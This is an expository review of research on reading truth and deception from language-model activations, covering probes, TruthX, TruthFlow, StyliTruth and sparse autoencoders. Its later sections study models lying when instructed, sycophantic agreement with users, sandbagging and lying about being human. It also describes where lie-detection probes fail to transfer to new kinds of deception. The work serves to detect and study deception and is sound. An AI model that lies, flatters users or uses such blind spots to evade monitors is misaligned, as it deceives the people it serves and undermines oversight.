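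They summarised the pattern by fitting a model in which every possible group of domains has its own set of shared directions, and erasing a domain removes all the sets it belongs to. A penalty kept the total number of directions small. The best fit relied mostly on sets shared by three to six domains, such as ethical, definitional and logical truth. The penalty favours shared sets because one shared set can explain many results, so it should favour a set shared by all domains even more. The fit gave that set little weight, because otherwise erasing any domain would have stopped all transfer. The fit supports intermediate directions only if LEACE removes everything that two domains share, which is a strong assumption for a method that removes a single direction.

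### Sycophancy before and after post-training

A chat model starts as a *base model*, which has learned only to predict text. *Post-training* then turns it into an assistant. Ying and colleagues trained probes on four kinds of truth, leaving out the ethical judgements, and tested them on sycophantic lying in both versions of each model. In Llama-70B, the AUROC was 0.74 for the base model and 0.62 for the chat model. In Llama-8B, the scores were 0.74 and 0.59. The probe directions for truth and for sycophantic lying were also more similar in the base models than in the chat models.

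They conclude that post-training makes models represent sycophantic lying less like other kinds of falsehood, and suggest that this may help explain why chat models are more sycophantic. The evidence is weaker outside the Llama family. In two Qwen models, the directions became less similar only when the probes were trained with a much stronger penalty on large weights.

Post-training creates some kinds of sycophancy but not others. In *Locating Sycophancy Across Training Stages in Open Language Models*, Yao, Parihar and colleagues (2026) tested 13 model versions from five families at different stages of training. Base models already shifted towards an answer endorsed by someone in the prompt, and generally shifted further for a professor than for an unreliable stranger. Post-training preserved the direction of 196 out of 200 such comparisons.

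When the user objected with "Are you sure? I don't think that's right", base models almost never dropped the answers they had held most firmly, but released chat models dropped between 6% and 52% of theirs.

In Ying and colleagues' dataset, the user gives an opinion before the model answers. Yao and colleagues found this kind of sycophancy in base models, so it can't originate in post-training, although post-training could strengthen it. *Tracing mechanisms of sycophantic agreement in language models* (2026) reports such an increase in Llama-3.1-8B. The paper examined attention heads, the separate units that make up a layer's attention step. After instruction tuning, the ten strongest early heads carrying a stated opinion more than doubled in effect, while the heads that retrieve the answer hardly changed.

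A stronger opinion signal might also explain the drop in AUROC from 0.74 to 0.62. If the chat model's activations vary more with what the user said, this variation could mask a truth signal that hasn't moved. The AUROCs alone can't distinguish the two explanations, though the less similar probe directions give some support to Ying and colleagues' account.

In *How Does Alignment Tuning Shape Representations of Sycophancy and Related Cue-Induced Biases*, Gupta, Zhang and colleagues (2026) give post-training a larger role. They found that misleading hints swayed base models much less than post-trained models, and that base models had a weaker internal signal of the hints. Yao and colleagues attribute part of such disagreements to measuring influence by counting changed answers. A model changes its answer only if the hint outweighs its confidence, so the count depends on both. Gupta and colleagues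 also found that biases with similar effects on behaviour were represented along different directions. If so, a probe trained on one kind of sycophancy may miss another.

### One shared direction, or a sum of separate ones?

The strongest evidence for a general direction is the probe trained on all ten datasets, but a probe can do well on many domains without finding anything they share. Suppose truth about cities lies entirely in the first coordinate, at (1, 0, 0) for true and (−1, 0, 0) for false, and truth about chemistry lies entirely in the second. A probe trained on both will find (1, 1, 0), the sum of two unrelated directions, which scores every true statement in either domain 1 and every false one −1. If truth about law lies in the third coordinate, the same probe scores every legal statement 0 and performs at chance.

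A space with 8,192 coordinates has plenty of room for ten separate directions. Ying and colleagues raise the possibility of separate directions as one explanation for why their general direction could detect truth but was poor at steering.

The five general directions found by INLP are evidence against the simplest version of this idea. In the example, removing (1, 1, 0) leaves true city statements at (½, −½, 0) and true chemistry statements at (−½, ½, 0). These points are opposites, so any direction that now classifies statements correctly in one subject gets them backwards in the other, and a second general direction is impossible. In real activations, however, INLP can leave some of the truth signal behind, as it did in the comparison with LEACE, and the later directions could be detecting what remains.

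A better test is to leave a whole domain out of training and test the probe on it. Ying and colleagues tested their joint probe on new examples, but only from datasets it had trained on. Liu and colleagues left out whole tasks, and their probes averaged about 70% accuracy on them. This suggests that probes trained on varied data can capture something shared across tasks, though not enough for a reliable lie detector.

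In *Probe Generalization as Subspace Selection for OOD Deception Detection*, Yoo and Skapars (2026) found that a useful shared direction can exist even when ordinary training misses it. They trained probes on deceptive role-play in Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct and tested them on other kinds of deception. They then restricted the probes to a few *principal components*, the directions along which the role-play activations varied most. In one version, they used labelled test data to choose which of the top 100 components to keep, but still fitted the probe's weights to role-play alone. In another, they used a language model to select components that seemed, from role-play examples, likely to apply more widely.

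| Test data | All components | Chosen with test labels | Chosen by a language model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reports about insider trading | 0.706 | 0.929 | 0.881 |
| Sandbagging | 0.606 | 0.832 | 0.662 |

The role-play data therefore contained a direction that worked fairly well on sandbagging, even though the ordinary probe barely beat chance. This directly supports Ying and colleagues' point about poor transfer. Keeping only the components that the ordinary probe weighted most heavily didn't help, which suggests that the probe relied on details of the role-play scenarios.

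The result is weaker evidence for a single general direction. Yoo and Skapars chose a different set of components for each test dataset, and only five components appeared in more than one set. Role-play may share one direction with insider trading and another with sandbagging, like the partly shared directions in FLEED. Choosing the right components also required labelled examples of the new kind of deception, which a developer would not have for an unfamiliar kind of lie. The language model worked without such examples, but it closed 78% of the gap on insider trading and only 25% on sandbagging.

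### Sentences that no probe can classify

A probe that covered every domain in these experiments would still make mistakes on some sentences. Jansma (2026), in *Truth is not a direction*, adapts an argument from the logician Alfred Tarski, who proved that no sufficiently expressive language can define truth for all its own sentences. Consider a probe that labels every sentence TRUE or FALSE, and give it this one:

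"The truth probe's score for this sentence evaluates to FALSE."

Suppose a sentence says that a truth probe will label it FALSE. The probe is wrong either way, because the sentence is correct if the probe outputs FALSE and incorrect if it outputs TRUE. English can describe any such probe and its outputs, so every probe has a sentence like this. Neither better training data nor a nonlinear classifier can remove the problem.

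Jansma tested a small probe for Qwen3.5-4B on ordinary and paradoxical sentences. The probe classified 94% of the 36 ordinary test sentences correctly, but its scores for the paradoxical ones followed no clear pattern. Self-reference alone was not the cause, because the probe correctly classified "This sentence is written in English".

Allowing truth scores between 0 and 1 helps with the simplest paradox. If "This sentence is not true" has the score x, consistency requires x = 1 − x, so x is 0.5. But "This sentence has truth score less than 0.5" still has no consistent score. If its score is below 0.5, the sentence is true and should score 1. Otherwise, it is false and should score 0.

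The argument rules out a perfect truth probe but matters little for ordinary uses. A monitor that checks claims about medicine or a company's accounts doesn't need to classify sentences about its own output. Tarski's theorem allows a definition of truth for a limited language if the definition is stated in a richer one. Similarly, a probe could be accurate on every sentence that doesn't refer to the probe itself. Jansma also considers truth probes useful and notes that Tarski's result has not seriously hindered mathematics.

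The argument also doesn't help decide whether there is one truth direction or many. A system with a separate probe for each subject and a rule for choosing among them would still give one verdict per sentence, so a sentence about that verdict would defeat it in the same way.

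## Can an autoencoder separate truth from meaning?

The methods described so far search for truth directions in activations as the model produces them. *TruthX* (Zhang, Yu and Feng, 2024) instead trains an *autoencoder*, a network that turns its input into a code and then rebuilds the input from that code. This autoencoder splits each activation into two codes, one for truthfulness and one for meaning. TruthX edits only the truthfulness code, which is meant to make the model more truthful without disturbing the rest of what it says.

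### Two codes for one activation

TruthX trains on questions that each have a true and a false answer. One example in the paper is "Are you a human?", with the true answer "No, I'm an AI assistant" and the false answer "Yes, I'm Bob". TruthX runs the model on the question followed by each answer, and keeps activations only for tokens that occur in both answers, such as those in "I'm". The two sets of activations then come from the same words and the same question, and only the rest of the answer differs.

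Most truth probes read the residual stream. TruthX instead reads the outputs that each attention step and each feed-forward network (the small neural network that follows it) add to that stream. A 32-layer model has 64 such outputs.

Let x⁺ be the activation for "I'm" in the true answer and x⁻ the one in the false answer, each with 4,096 numbers. Two small neural networks turn every activation x into a truth code t and a meaning code m, each with 1,024 numbers. A decoder then combines the codes to rebuild the activation:

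x′ = Dec(m + Attn(m, t))

Attn is an attention step in which the meaning code controls how the truth code enters the mixture. Training minimises the sum of three losses. The reconstruction loss is the mean squared error between the original and the rebuilt activation:

L_recon = MSE(x, x′)

The *contrastive* loss gives the two codes their different roles. For a code s, a set S⁺ of codes that should resemble it and a set S⁻ that should not, it is

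C(s, S⁺, S⁻) = −log [ Σ_{S⁺} exp(sim(s, s′)/0.1) / Σ_{S⁺ and S⁻} exp(sim(s, s′)/0.1) ]

where sim is cosine similarity. The loss is close to 0 when s is much more similar to the codes in S⁺ than to those in S⁻. For "I'm" in the true answer, the sets are:

| Code | Should resemble | Should differ from |
|---|---|---|
| Truth code t⁺ | Truth codes from all true answers | Truth codes from all false answers |
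| Meaning code m⁺ | The meaning code of "I'm" in the false answer | Meaning codes of all other tokens from true answers |

For "I'm" in the false answer, true and false swap places. Writing T and M for the sets of all truth and meaning codes,

L_truth = C(t⁺, T⁺, T⁻) + C(t⁻, T⁻, T⁺)

L_sem = C(m⁺, m⁻, other M⁺) + C(m⁻, m⁺, other M⁻)

The editing loss trains the decoder to cope with altered codes. It swaps the truth codes of the two activations and requires each result to match the other activation:

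L_edit = MSE(x⁻, Dec(m⁺ + Attn(m⁺, t⁻))) + MSE(x⁺, Dec(m⁻ + Attn(m⁻, t⁺)))

In the example, the meaning code from "No, I'm an AI assistant" and the truth code from "Yes, I'm Bob" should together rebuild the activation from "Yes, I'm Bob".

After training, the editing direction δ is the average truth code of the true answers minus that of the false ones. While the model writes an answer, TruthX encodes each activation and calculates

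Δ = Dec(m + Attn(m, t + δ)) − Dec(m + Attn(m, t − δ))

TruthX then replaces x with x + αΔ, where α sets the strength of the edit. Any decoding error shared by the two terms in Δ cancels out. The direction δ is the same for every token, but Δ can vary because it also depends on m and t. TruthX edits only the ten of the 64 outputs whose truth codes best separate true answers from false ones.

In one example, when asked what type of animal it was, the unedited Llama-2-7B-Chat said it was a human. With the edit, it said it was a computer program without a body, and with the edit reversed, it said "I am a dragon."

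### Results on TruthfulQA and elsewhere

Zhang and colleagues trained TruthX on half of the TruthfulQA questions and tested it on the other half, then swapped the halves. In one test, the model wrote its own answers, and the score was the percentage judged truthful multiplied by the percentage judged informative. In the other, MC1, the model had to assign the best answer a higher probability than any false one.

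Across 13 models, the edit raised the score for written answers by an average of about 21 points and MC1 by 15. The gain for written answers ranged from 2 points in ChatGLM3-6B to 34 in Llama-2-7B-Chat. Thirty training questions and ten validation questions were enough to raise Llama-2-7B-Chat from 31.9% to 63.8%, almost as high as the 65.8% it reached with 408. The direction must therefore capture something simple that many questions share, which could be truth or a habit such as doubting the question's premise.

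The researchers removed parts of the system to see which ones mattered:

| Version of TruthX on Llama-2-7B-Chat | MC1 |
|---|---|
| No editing | 34.6% |
| Full system | 54.2% |
| Without the contrastive loss | 34.6% |
| Without the editing loss | 45.4% |
| Without the meaning code | 43.7% |
| Trained on all tokens, not just shared ones | 41.6% |

The contrastive loss is essential. Separating the codes also helps, but the system achieves almost half of its gain without a meaning code.

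The edit transferred only weakly to other datasets. Without further training, it raised Llama-2-7B-Chat's accuracy on Natural Questions from 54.9% to 59.6%. The gains were only 0.04 points on TriviaQA and 0.2 to 1.2 points on three versions of FACTOR, a test of choosing the factually correct way to continue a text. Inference-time intervention, an earlier method that steers individual attention heads, did worse on FACTOR, lowering scores by 11 to 13 points. The weak transfer matches what Liu and colleagues found for probes trained only on TruthfulQA.

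How well an autoencoder worked on another model depended on whether the two models were related. An autoencoder trained on Llama-2-7B-Chat raised the MC1 of its base model, Llama-2-7B, by 17 points, but one trained on Mistral-7B lowered Llama-2-7B-Chat's MC1 by 16. Fine-tuning seems to leave the editing direction largely intact, while models trained separately arrange their activations differently.

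### What later users found

Hu, He and colleagues (2024), in *Mitigating Large Language Model Hallucination with Faithful Finetuning*, applied the published TruthX autoencoder to Llama-2-7B with the recommended settings. Its MC1 score on TruthfulQA rose from 24.6% to 50.7%. On the FACTOR benchmark, accuracy rose from 58.7% to 62.3% for Wikipedia text but fell from 72.2% to 63.7% for news. They suggest that TruthX had overfitted to TruthfulQA. The size of the drop on news is uncertain, because Zhang and colleagues reported an MC1 of 31.8% for the same unedited model, so the unedited scores may come from a different set-up.

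Wang, Cao and colleagues (2025), in *TruthFlow*, found much smaller benefits on TruthfulQA itself:

| Llama-2-7B-Chat | Reported by Zhang and colleagues | Reported by Wang and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| MC1, before and after editing | 34.6% → 54.2% | 32.0% → 31.5% |
| Truthful × informative | 31.9% → 65.5% | 44.6% → 49.5% |

Wang and colleagues used GPT-4 to grade written answers, whereas Zhang and colleagues used fine-tuned versions of GPT-3. This could explain part of the difference in the second row, but not a difference in MC1, which is scored without a grader. A weaker edit might explain the first row, because Zhang and colleagues used a strength of 4.5 for multiple choice and 1 for written answers. Hu and colleagues also used 4.5 and got a large gain. If edit strength is the reason, the main results depend on tuning α separately for each kind of test.

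The multiple-choice format also has problems. According to *DISCO* (2025), TruthfulQA's creators now recommend a version in which the model chooses between the best correct answer and the best incorrect one.

### Does the training force truth and meaning apart?

If the separation were complete, no classifier could predict truth from the meaning code or topic from the truth code. The losses encourage some separation but don't require either result.

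Suppose each token's meaning code has its own coordinate, set to 1, plus one shared coordinate that is +0.1 in true answers and −0.1 in false ones. A probe on the shared coordinate would distinguish true answers from false ones perfectly. Yet the codes for "I'm" in a true answer and a false one would have a cosine of 0.98, while codes for different tokens would be almost at right angles. With 1,000 other tokens to distinguish, the contrastive loss for one code would be about 0.06, compared with 6.9 for codes that don't distinguish the tokens at all. Removing the shared coordinate would lower the loss only to 0.04, so training would put little pressure on the autoencoder to remove the last traces of truth.

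Topic can survive in the truth code too. Imagine these codes, with equal numbers of each kind:

| Answer | Truth code |
|---|---|
| True, about cities | (1, 0) |
| False, about cities | (−1, 0) |
| True, about law | (0, 1) |
| False, about law | (0, −1) |

The codes reveal the topic perfectly, but the loss for each one is only about 0.00005. The loss formula adds up the similarities before taking the logarithm, so a true code can have a low loss by resembling other true codes on the same topic. The editing direction would be (1, 1), the sum of two topic-specific directions.

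The editing loss even rewards keeping some content in the truth code. The two meaning codes for "I'm" are nearly the same, so a swap succeeds only if the truth code carries whatever else differs between the activations. In the example, this includes whether "I'm" follows "Yes" or "No". If a question asks for a capital city, the truth code could include which city the answer names.

Zhang and colleagues' evidence covers only part of what a test of separation would need:

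| Test | Meaning code | Truth code |
|---|---|---|
| Can a classifier read truth? | Two-dimensional plot only | About 90% accuracy at the best layers |
| Can a classifier read topic? | No result | No result |
| Does editing change MC1? | No (34.6%) | Yes (54.2%, or 15.5% when reversed) |

In the plot, true and false answers overlap in the meaning space and form distinct groups in the truth space. But the plot compresses 1,024 numbers into two, so it could easily lose a small, consistent difference, like the ±0.1 above, that a linear probe would readily detect.

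The editing results are stronger evidence about how the codes control the model's output. Edits along random directions in the truth space hardly changed MC1, and edits to the meaning code left it unchanged but sometimes made the model's text repetitive or garbled. This shows that the two codes have different effects on the model, but not that they contain different information, because information that can be decoded from a code may not affect the output when the code is edited.

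Research on other problems offers suitable tests. *Reliable Control-Point Selection for Steering Reasoning in Large Language Models* (2026) split the activations for 100 maths questions into a part meant to capture content and a remainder, then trained a classifier on each to identify the branch of maths. With 16 directions in the content part, its classifier was 48 percentage points more accurate than the remainder's. With only one or two, its classifier was less accurate than the remainder's, so the label "content" would have been misleading.

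*GDLAM* (2026), a paper about robots, uses another measure, the *mutual information gap*, to check whether one part of a code is uniquely informative about a property. If half the answers are true, knowing whether an answer is true provides 1 bit of information. If the truth code provides 0.9 bits of this and the meaning code provides 0.1, the gap is 0.8. With the ±0.1 coordinate above, both codes could provide the full bit, and the gap would be 0. No study appears to have published either measurement for TruthX.

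### What a higher score can mean

Without such measurements, a higher TruthfulQA score shows only that an edit moves answers in the direction the benchmark rewards. Joshi and colleagues' fine-tuned model may have improved partly because it learned to answer "no". Similarly, because *TruthfulQA* (Lin, Hilton and Evans, 2021) targets popular misconceptions, an edit that made a model more likely to reject claims could raise its score even on topics where it lacked the relevant facts.

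When asked whom one would see at 123 Sesame Street, a model edited with TruthX answered in several repetitive sentences that no such address exists. With the edit reversed, it answered in one short sentence that mentioned Elmo and a pet dragon. The topic stayed the same, but length and caution changed along with truthfulness. In another example, the edited model wrote that someone who picks up a penny "will not receive any money", which is sceptical but false.

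Similar problems arise outside TruthfulQA. *Evaluating the Semantic Specificity of Representation Steering in Language Models* (2026) warns that an edit can seem to repair a model's reasoning when it only changes how often the model gives each label. One could test TruthX on surprising truths, where scepticism leads to the wrong answer. If its direction represents truth, editing along it should improve the model's answers there too.

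### A different correction for each question

Wang and colleagues doubted that one vector could correct the model's answers to every question. For each TruthfulQA question, they subtracted the average activation over the false answer from the average over the true one. In a plot of Llama-2-7B-Chat's thirteenth layer, only some of these differences pointed along the overall trend.

Their method, TruthFlow, predicts a separate correction for each question. Let h be the activation at the last token of the question, and d the difference between the true and false answers. The method draws a straight line from h to d,

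z = (1 − u)h + u·d, with u running from 0 to 1

and trains a network v to output the step that leads along it, by minimising

‖(d − h) − v(u, z)‖²

Given only a new question, the network starts at h and follows its own predicted steps until u reaches 1, which gives an estimate of d. TruthFlow then keeps only the part of this estimate that lies along the 10 to 20 directions that best summarise the training differences, and adds that part to every token's activation at one middle layer.

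On six models, the percentage of truthful answers rose by an average of 7.7 points. The clearest evidence about entanglement comes from leaving out the last filtering step:

| Truthful × informative | Llama-3-8B | Gemma-2-9B |
|---|---|---|
| No editing | 48.0% | 58.3% |
| Question-specific correction, unfiltered | 48.2% | 64.7% |
| Question-specific correction, filtered | 61.2% | 73.4% |

In Llama 3, the question-specific correction had almost no effect until the filter restricted it to directions shared across questions. Wang and colleagues explain that the raw differences contain a lot of information about the question besides truth. This also weakens their argument from the plot, because a true and a false answer differ in wording and content. The differences would therefore point in various directions even if the model had a single truth direction.

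The results are consistent with a few shared truth directions, used in different proportions for different questions. A stricter test would compare TruthFlow with one fixed vector, filtered the same way and added at the same layer. The baselines don't include such a vector, so part of TruthFlow's advantage could come from the filter rather than from tailoring the correction to the question.

Tailoring did not solve the problem of transfer either. After training on TruthfulQA, TruthFlow raised the share of Llama 3's answers that were truthful by 0.1 percentage points on HaluEval, a collection of questions with plausible false answers, by 0.2 on Natural Questions and by 0.9 on TriviaQA. Inference-time intervention lowered that share by 5 to 11 points on the same datasets.

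Some 2026 methods take a middle course by grouping similar activations. *IDEEA* (2026) matches its steering to clusters of activations. *Search for Truth from Reasoning* (2026), which steers whole sentences while a model reasons, found that Qwen3-1.7B did substantially worse without the clustering step. The paper also found that a direction corrected for scatter within the true and false groups worked better than the difference between the two groups' means. Sadeghi and Becker found the reverse for short answers, so the best way to calculate a truth direction may depend on the task.

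### Separating truth from writing style

Style is a useful test of separation because a writer can change it without changing the facts. In *Balancing Stylization and Truth via Disentangled Representation Steering*, Shen, Sun and colleagues (2025) found that steering a model towards a style often made it less truthful. In one case, a model steered to write like Shakespeare generated the claim that birds could add numbers as well as people can.

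They looked for the cause in individual attention heads. In each head, they compared the average difference between stylised and ordinary answers with the average difference between true and false ones. These two directions overlapped more in heads that were sensitive to both style and truthfulness than in other heads.

Their method, StyliTruth, first uses probes to choose the heads most sensitive to style and those most sensitive to truth. In heads that belong to both groups, it finds the main style directions and removes them from the truth differences:

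D′ = D(I − VVᵀ)

Each row of D is the difference between a true and a false answer, and the columns of V are the style directions, which are at right angles to each other and have length 1. The main directions of D′ form the truth subspace, which is at right angles to the style subspace by construction. As the model generates text, StyliTruth steers in both subspaces, and it steers each token more strongly when the activation is further from its target.

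The researchers tested Qwen1.5-14B-Chat on English questions in Shakespeare's style and Chinese ones in the style of *Dream of the Red Chamber*, an eighteenth-century novel. DRESS, an earlier method, isolates style but not truth. LM-Steer alters the model's output representations.

| Method | Shakespeare: in style | Shakespeare: truthful and informative | Red Chamber: in style | Red Chamber: truthful and informative |
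|---|---|---|---|---|
| LM-Steer | 39% | 24% | 8% | 60% |
| DRESS | 98% | 33% | 99% | 31% |
| StyliTruth | 98% | 39% | 91% | 50% |

All the truthfulness scores are multiples of 1/72, which suggests that the test had only 72 questions. If so, StyliTruth's lead over DRESS was 4 answers for Shakespeare and 14 for the Chinese novel. LM-Steer, which barely changed the style, scored highest for truthfulness, so StyliTruth's weaker style in Chinese may explain some of its larger lead there.

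In the Chinese test, leaving out the separation step lowered the truthfulness score from 50% to 32%, so separation seems to help. Leaving out the token-by-token adjustment lowered it further, to 20%. Some of style steering's damage to truthfulness may therefore come from steering too strongly at the wrong tokens, not from overlapping directions.

Making two edits perpendicular also doesn't make their effects on the model independent. Suppose the style direction in a head is (1, 0) and the model reads truth along (2, 1). StyliTruth removes the style component, which leaves (0, 1), and steers truth along that direction. Moving one unit along the style direction still changes the truth score by 2, because (2, 1)·(1, 0) = 2. Steering along (0, 1) can compensate for this change but can't prevent it.

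The removal step may discard more truth information than Shen and colleagues estimate. They put the loss at K/d, the number of style directions divided by the number of dimensions in the activation, which is tiny. This estimate assumes that truth differences are no more likely to lie along the style directions than along any others, but StyliTruth applies the step in exactly the heads where the two overlap. In the same example, removing the (1, 0) direction from (2, 1) discards four-fifths of its squared length, whereas K/d is one half.

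Shen and colleagues ran one check that the TruthX experiments lack. They plotted stylised and ordinary answers in the truth subspace, and the two groups were distinct before the separation step but largely overlapped after it. This overlap is likely once the main style directions are removed, and the plot shows only two dimensions, but the check does test whether an unwanted property remains visible in the truth part. A similar test for topic would use true and false answers on several subjects and train a classifier to identify the subject from the truth part.

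In *Disentangling Steering Vectors*, Hiramatsu, Atarashi and colleagues (2026) describe a way to find unwanted components of a steering vector without naming them in advance. They matched activations from unsafe replies with the most similar ones from safe replies, then trained a small sparse autoencoder on the differences to describe each one as a combination of a few learned features. The ordinary difference-of-means vector for unsafe behaviour contained components related to refusing requests, and removing them changed the model's behaviour in a targeted way. Applying the same procedure to a truth vector could show whether components for scepticism, answer length or particular topics account for part of its effect.

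## Do sparse features isolate truth better than linear probes?

TruthX needs true/false labels to separate what its two codes represent, but a *sparse autoencoder* (SAE) is trained without them. The SAE learns to express activations as combinations of a few features from a large dictionary, and researchers then work out what each feature responds to. A feature that responded to false statements on every subject would be good evidence that the model separates truth from topic, because the SAE wasn't trained to find truth.

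### How a sparse autoencoder works

An SAE first encodes an activation x as a much longer list of features f, then decodes the list to get an approximation x′:

f = ReLU(W_enc x + b_enc)

x′ = W_dec f + b_dec

ReLU replaces negative numbers with 0, so each feature is either inactive or positive. Training minimises

|x − x′|² + λ Σ fᵢ

The left-hand term rewards accurate reconstruction, and the right-hand term penalises active features. Some newer SAEs keep only the k largest features (TopK) or set every feature below a learned threshold to 0 (JumpReLU). *Falsehood and Impossibility Are Different Directions in an AI's Representation of Language* (2026) used an SAE to turn activations of 2,560 numbers into 16,384 features, about 11 of which were active per prompt.

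Each feature has its own direction dᵢ in activation space, so x is roughly b_dec + Σ fᵢdᵢ. The score of a linear probe w is therefore roughly

w·x ≈ w·b_dec + Σ fᵢ(w·dᵢ)

The probe adds up all the active features, each weighted by how closely its direction aligns with the probe's weight vector w. Training finds whatever mixture fits the labels, which may include features for a confounder. A single sparse feature can't be adjusted to fit the labels, so it may be purer than a probe but also less accurate.

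The sparsity penalty can also discourage a general feature for falsehood. Suppose an activation has one coordinate for cities, one for animals and one for falsehood, so a false statement about a city sits at (1, 0, 1). If an SAE has separate "city" and "false" features, the penalty for this statement is 1 + 1 = 2. A single feature for "false statement about a city", pointing along (1, 0, 1)/√2, reconstructs the activation equally well with a penalty of √2, or about 1.41. With 1,000 topics, this takes 2,000 features (one for true statements and one for false statements about each topic) instead of 1,001, but a dictionary of 131,072 can hold them all. An SAE may therefore split falsehood by topic even if the model has one general truth direction.

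Something similar happens with simpler concepts. An SAE can learn one feature for words starting with L and another for "lion", and the general feature may then stay inactive on "lion" (Paulo and Belrose, 2025, *Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features*).

### Sparse features on 113 tasks

Kantamneni, Engels and colleagues (2025), in *Are Sparse Autoencoders Useful?*, compared sparse features with ordinary probes on 113 yes/no tasks, including spotting spam and judging answers from TruthfulQA. For each task, they chose the 16 or 128 features of Gemma-2-9B whose average activations differed most between the two classes, and trained a logistic regression on them.

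They then tested whether adding sparse features would help a researcher who already had five standard methods, including logistic regression on activations, and who picked whichever did best on validation data. With plenty of balanced data, sparse features did best on validation data for 14 of the 113 tasks, and adding them slightly lowered the average test score. They also didn't help when training examples were few, unbalanced or partly mislabelled.

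How often sparse probes won depended heavily on the baseline. When they could use every token in a text instead of only the last, they beat ordinary last-token probes on 19.6% of a sample of 60 tasks, up from 2.2%. When the ordinary probes could also use every token, the figure fell to 8.7%.

Sparse features also often transferred worse than logistic regression. One task was to detect the phrase "living room". The best feature had an AUROC of 0.99 on English text but 0.64 after translation into French, and it was inactive on the French phrase. Its automatic description mentioned living rooms and parlours but not its dependence on English. A feature for "false" found in English could also fail in other languages.

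### Recognising questions without an answer

Detecting whether a question can be answered from the information given is closer to detecting truth than most of these tasks are, because answerability is abstract and takes different forms in different subjects. In *Do Sparse Autoencoders Generalize?*, Heindrich, Torr and colleagues (2025) searched 131,072 features of an instruction-tuned Gemma 2 model for ones that detect answerability. They used 2,000 examples from SQuAD, a dataset of passages with questions that the passage may or may not answer. For each promising feature they fitted only a scale and a cut-off, whereas the linear probe had a weight for every number in the activation.

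On new SQuAD questions, the best features were about 80% accurate and the probe about 90%. The researchers then tested both, unchanged, on four other datasets:

| Test data | An unanswerable example | Result at layer 31 |
|---|---|---|
| Short passages (IDK) | Asking where an arrest took place when the passage doesn't say | A few features match the probe |
| Yes/no questions (BoolQ) | A question paired with the wrong passage | Features do badly |
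| Equations | Calculating n × t when t has no value | Several features and the probe do well |
| Celebrities | Asking the age of someone with an invented name | A few features do fairly well, the probe badly |

The celebrity result suggests that an unsupervised feature can sometimes avoid a mistake that a probe learns from its labels. But Heindrich and colleagues could not tell from SQuAD alone which features would transfer. When they searched each dataset separately, they found a feature with over 80% accuracy for each one. At layer 20, the features that worked well on yes/no questions, equations and celebrities were not the ones they had selected using SQuAD. Combining up to five features raised accuracy on SQuAD but did not beat the best single feature on the other datasets.

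The main results use each feature's value before the activation function sets low values to zero. At that stage a feature is a weighted sum of the activation's entries, like a linear probe, except that its weights are learned by reconstructing activations rather than by predicting labels. The comparison therefore tests how the direction was learned more than it tests sparsity. Using the values after low ones were set to zero left fewer useful features but didn't change the overall findings.

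### Detecting lies in Gemma 2

In *Beyond Liars' Bench*, Moustafa, Feser and Mai (2026) compared sparse features with ordinary activations on lies. They trained seven kinds of probe on Gemma-2-27B, once on activations from layer 31 of 46 and once on the 131,072 SAE features computed from those activations. They trained the probes on 1,000 examples from DolusChat, which contains fabrications, omissions and exaggerations, and tested them on data from Liars' Bench, a collection of lies told by open-weight models.

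The table gives AUROCs for logistic regression and for a "ceiling" probe trained on half of each test set. The ceiling probe uses the model's activations after someone asks the model whether its last response was deceptive.

| What the model lies about | Activations | SAE features | Ceiling, activations | Ceiling, SAE features |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Itself, such as whether it is human | 0.67 | 0.67 | 0.92 | 0.92 |
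| Knowing the user's gender | 0.51 | 0.46 | 0.77 | 0.78 |
| Answers to questions in a harmful context | 0.48 | 0.48 | 0.61 | 0.61 |
| Knowing how to do something hazardous | 0.35 | 0.31 | 0.79 | 0.76 |

The ceiling scores are nearly equal, so the SAE keeps most of the information about lying that a linear probe can use, but it doesn't make that information transfer better. Most of the transferred probes score so close to chance that the experiment could hardly reveal a small advantage for either representation.

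There is only thin evidence for the partial exception that Moustafa and colleagues see in the two harm-related tests. SAE features raised the AUROC by at most 0.01 on the questions in a harmful context, and lowered it for every kind of probe on hazardous knowledge. Some probes caught more lies at the standard cut-off. For example, a probe that combines pairs of features caught 36% of lies on hazardous knowledge, up from 20%. But its AUROC fell from 0.54 to 0.48, so it was probably labelling more responses as lies overall.

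### What changes when a model is told to lie

A sparse feature could still show something about deception that an accuracy score doesn't. In *When Truthful Representations Flip Under Deceptive Instructions?*, Long, Fu and colleagues (2025) gave Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct and Gemma-2-9B-Instruct factual statements to label "True" or "False". One prompt described an honest assistant and asked for a correct assessment, another described a dishonest assistant and asked for an incorrect one, and a neutral prompt did neither.

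The models mostly followed the instructions on simple affirmative statements. Llama's accuracy fell from 97% under the truthful instruction to 10% under the deceptive one, and Gemma's from 98% to 16%.

Long and colleagues then trained probes to predict the instructed answer from the last token before the model replied, with separate probes for each layer and instruction. These are the accuracies for TTPD, Bürger and colleagues' classifier:

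| Model and layer | Truthful | Neutral | Deceptive |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama, layer 8 | 52.9% | 52.0% | 52.5% |
| Llama, layer 12 | 69.7% | 69.8% | 69.1% |
| Llama, layer 16 | 82.6% | 85.6% | 79.2% |
| Llama, layer 32 | 81.6% | 83.9% | 77.9% |
| Gemma, layer 14 | 53.7% | 54.0% | 53.3% |
| Gemma, layer 21 | 82.5% | 84.7% | 84.2% |
| Gemma, layer 32 | 85.7% | 85.0% | 74.6% |

The answer becomes readable at about the same depth under all three instructions. Long and colleagues infer that the model keeps its factual signal when it lies and changes only which word it outputs. The probes can't establish this, because the required answer under the deceptive instruction is always the opposite of the truth. As in Jayabahu's game, a probe could predict either one by reading the other. Applying one fixed probe under all three instructions would have been a better test.

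Long and colleagues averaged each sparse feature over a dataset under truthful, neutral and deceptive instructions, then compared the averages. The truthful and neutral averages stayed close in every layer of Llama, with a cosine similarity above 0.95 and more than 80% of active features in common. The deceptive averages diverged sharply from them between layers 10 and 16. The difference was largest at layer 16 in Llama and layer 21 in Gemma, about where the probes became accurate. The shift also appeared on messier datasets, where a two-dimensional plot of the activations had failed to separate true claims from false ones.

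They then ranked the features by

Δᵢ = |average of fᵢ when told to deceive − average of fᵢ when told to be truthful|

The top features behaved almost like switches. One at layer 16 of Llama was active almost only under the truthful instruction, and one at layer 32 almost only under the deceptive one. Long and colleagues call them "deception-associated features", but the ranking can't show what they detect. Suppose half the statements are false and the model always obeys:

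| What the feature detects | Average when truthful | Average when deceptive | Δ |
|---|---|---|---|
| The statement is false | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0 |
| The model is about to answer falsely | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| The prompt asks for dishonesty | 0 | 1 | 1 |

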